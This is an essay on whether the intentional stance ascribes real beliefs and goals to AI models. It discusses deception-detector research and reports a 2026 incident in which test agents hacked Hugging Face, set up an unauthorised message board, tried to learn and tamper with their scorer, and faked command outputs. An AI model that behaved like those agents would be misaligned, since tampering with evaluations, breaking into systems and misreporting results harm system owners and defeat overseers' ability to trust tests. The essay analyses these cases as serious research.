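Promising the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to their work. They could have done better, because they did when urged to, and the judges noticed the improvement. Someone who defends ascribing beliefs and goals to the models might say that they wanted the outcomes but did not believe in the sponsor. The last row is some evidence against this, because a harmful sponsor did make the work worse. But models are heavily trained to avoid helping with harm, and they could have responded to the harmful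 words without believing that any money would be paid.

This is an intentional-stance test, and the ascribed desires failed it on these tasks, although they easily passed the as-if test. The failure may not be general. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Friedman would ask which class of phenomena the fitted utilities are meant to predict. They predict forced choices very well and some kinds of advice, but they are not reliable predictors of effort.

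### What would count as a lie?

Many researchers want a detector that can tell when an AI is trying to deceive people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet check whether such a detector works, because that requires definite examples of both deception and honesty. They explicitly adopt Dennett's criterion for belief. They also call the argument that AI might scheme, or secretly work against its developers, "intrinsically intentional", since it can't be made without attributing beliefs and desires to the AI.

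Smith and colleagues are interested only in deception that depends on the target's state of mind, as when a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A stick insect, which fools birds without doing anything, does not qualify. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may just have learned that whining opens doors. One can test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a routine.

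The same test is harder to run on a language model, as an experiment with Google's model Gemini showed. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it repeated this to users. This behavior has at least three explanations.

| Explanation | What Gemini believes | What it is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| It is lying | It is Gemini | Make the user believe that it is Qwen |
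| It is playing a part | It is Gemini | Do what it takes the instructions to ask |
| Its belief has changed | It is Qwen | Tell the truth |

If a researcher had first asked Gemini its name without these instructions, they would have recorded that it believes it is Gemini, and then labelled "I am Qwen" a lie. Smith and colleagues think the third explanation fits better. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim that it was Qwen, unless the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen". They also examined a widely used honesty test in which the model plays a secret agent who must reassure the American president about a possible security breach. Gemini lied fluently, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When told it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to being Gemini.

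People's beliefs do not usually change like this, so an observer can learn what a person believes in one conversation and use it to recognize a lie in another. Smith and colleagues judge that the beliefs of language models depend far more on context than those of people or animals. The observer therefore needs to know what the model believes in the same conversation where it may be lying, and cannot rely on asking it there because the answer may also be a lie.

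An observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because its basic desires are fairly certain. Nobody knows what language models want, if anything, so the observer has to guess both their beliefs and their desires from behaviour. This is close to a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved cannot be solved without further assumptions. A chat model also only talks. If a man says his business is sound but moves his savings into his wife's name, the transfer is evidence that he doesn't believe what he says. When a chat model contradicts itself, the observer has no such action to help decide between its statements. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which write and run software may be better subjects.

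Even correct labels would not guarantee a working deception detector. Many proposed detectors are probes of the network's internal activity, which need something inside the model to differ reliably whenever it deceives. A chess program may make a certain kind of attack often enough for its opponent to prepare for it, yet have no component for that attack, because its moves come from a general search. If deception in a language model were like this, the model could meet Dennett's criterion and a probe might still have nothing to detect.

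Training a model to be honest raises a similar problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about the weather and is scored by people who check the answers. One possible AI reports what it believes, and another predicts what the checkers will accept. The two give the same answers as long as the checkers are always right. If the checkers later rely on a jammed wind gauge, the first AI might say it is windy while the second says it is calm. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the first AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely the second AI is, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the system.

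### Chimpanzees and chatbots

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The trainers of the best-known ape, a chimpanzee called Nim, believed that he was making sentences until the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who led the project, studied the films and concluded that Nim was largely copying and responding to his teachers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues thought that both groups of researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to ascribe human traits and lacked a clear theory to test.

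Smith and colleagues share much of this worry. They show that several standard examples of AI deception may be role-play or obedience. In one, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma model gave a wrong letter, as a deceiver would, but then explained that it had answered wrongly on purpose to disrupt the user's plan. Its response seems to reflect a conflict between refusing and following instructions.

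Smith and colleagues nevertheless defend the vocabulary of beliefs and goals. Programmers constantly say things like "it thinks I'm using the other tool", correct their instructions accordingly and get what they wanted. Researchers could avoid talk of belief by measuring only whether a model behaves differently when it is more obvious that somebody is testing it. Smith and colleagues consider this option promising, but it would no longer detect deception as such. The lesson from Nim is therefore mostly about evidence. Researchers who say that a model is trying to deceive should be able to name something it would do differently if it were only playing a part.

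### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

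The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which they had to obtain a secret piece of text to pass each task. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the reason they most often gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This differs from the obvious explanation for the break-in, which is that they wanted to steal the answers. Some agents had other reasons, including the wish to find solutions to particular tasks.

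The agents' actions support this ascription, as does what they wrote. Within hours of setting up an unauthorised message board on 8 July, they had a general method for working out the answers. By the time the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, most of them had little need to steal answers. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail any agent that had plainly cheated to get an answer. So they set traps that would send back information about the scorer, and persuaded some agents to end their own attempts early to trigger them, neither of which would help an agent that only wanted answers.

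An interpreter following Dennett's rules would explain the false belief much as Dennett explained the rumour about Jones. The agents had read a real document that described real checks, and reasoned sensibly from it to a mistaken view of how OpenAI was scoring them. Friedman's assumption of full information would have led to the wrong prediction, because agents that wanted to pass and knew how the scorer worked would have submitted their answers and stopped.

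The two motives also lead to different predictions about what such agents would do next.

| Situation | If they want the answers | If they want to know how they are scored |
|---|---|---|
| They already have the answers | They stop | They go on investigating the scorer |
| Developers put the answers out of reach but keep the scoring secret | They have no reason to break in | They still have a reason |
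| Developers explain the scoring fully, and the agents believe it | They still have a reason to break in | They have much less reason |

Only the first of these situations arose in July, and the agents acted as the second motive predicts. Testing the others would require rerunning the agents with different instructions. The investigators could not do this with the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

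Either motive is only a means to passing the test, and the goal of passing does not explain everything the agents did. An agent that cared only about its own result would not give up its attempt in order to help others, unless it thought it had already failed. Some agents did think they had failed, because they had seen an answer and believed this disqualified them. At least one other agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Ascribing a single desire to all 1,200 agents on the message board would not predict that this agent refused, or that about 700 of them joined the attack.

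It was similarly unclear whom the agents wanted to deceive. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made a command appear to produce a false result, which could fool a human reader as well as a scoring program. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This finding matters for predicting what they would do when no program is scoring them, but it rests heavily on the chains of thought. Smith and colleagues point out that an intention to deceive stated in a chain of thought is good evidence, but that chains of thought do not always reflect how a model reached its decision. In the full report, METR (2026) also acknowledges that the data left out some of the agents' communication, and that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

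Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) describes the events as "exactly what has been predicted". That is broadly fair, since the agents sought information, access and allies that nobody had authorised, as the convergence argument predicts. As with Dennett's chess player, the intentional stance predicted the kind of move but not the specific one. But the agents' goal was to pass a test that people had set. The incident therefore supports the prediction that agents will use drastic means to achieve the goals they are given. It is much weaker evidence that they have goals of their own that last from one task to the next.

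### Do successful predictions show that AI systems have beliefs?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply Dennett's test for belief to "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, plans and assigned goals. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. One agent there began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everybody in town, asked what they would like to do and changed its plans to suit them. It would be hard to say what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

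Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on Dennett's theory, and also on theories that identify a belief with a set of dispositions to act and think. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an unconscious system could be at most a borderline believer. Unusually, one can open a file and read a language agent's goal in plain English, which comes closer to Fodor's inner sentences than anything yet found in a brain. However, somebody typed that goal in, so the case doesn't show that a model develops goals by itself.

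Christian List thinks Dennett's definition makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) asks instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. For free will, he also requires that the system have more than one course of action open to it, and that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. He leaves open whether any current system meets these conditions. Experiments can address the last condition. Zhou and Ackerman's result counts against saying that the models' fitted preferences control how well they write. The Hugging Face agents' beliefs about the scorer, however, seem to have made a difference to what they did.

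David Chalmers suggests a more cautious term, "quasi-belief", in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also urges researchers to build systems that would keep a running log of an AI's beliefs and desires, based on its internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. Quasi-beliefs are enough if the aim is only to predict an AI, though Dennett would presumably have questioned how they differ from beliefs.

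Sceptics answer that people ascribe minds so readily that their success at it proves little. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which viewers of a short film of moving triangles and circles saw a story of pursuit and conflict. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding. Freire and colleagues accept that describing an AI as if it had goals can be useful, but think the claim that it has real intentions needs separate evidence. Better conversation might make the illusion stronger. This is a good objection to relying on impressions, but a weaker one to Dennett's test. ELIZA would fail that test because anyone who knew its few rules for rearranging the user's words could predict it better without mentioning understanding.

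Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, doubts that any test could be enough. If a multiplying machine looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and it gets 120 sums right, we know only that those 120 entries are correct. Worden thinks a neural network is in the same position, because the only full theory of it is a list of billions of connection strengths. That overlooks the possibility of a short theory at a higher level. By Worden's own standard, we should believe a theory when it is simple and accounts for a lot of data, and "it is trying to find out how it is scored" is a very short theory of what hundreds of agents did in July. But Worden is right that such a theory offers no guarantees. Even when the evidence for a desire is good, we can use it to predict only what a system will probably try, and a safety engineer wants to know what the system will never do.
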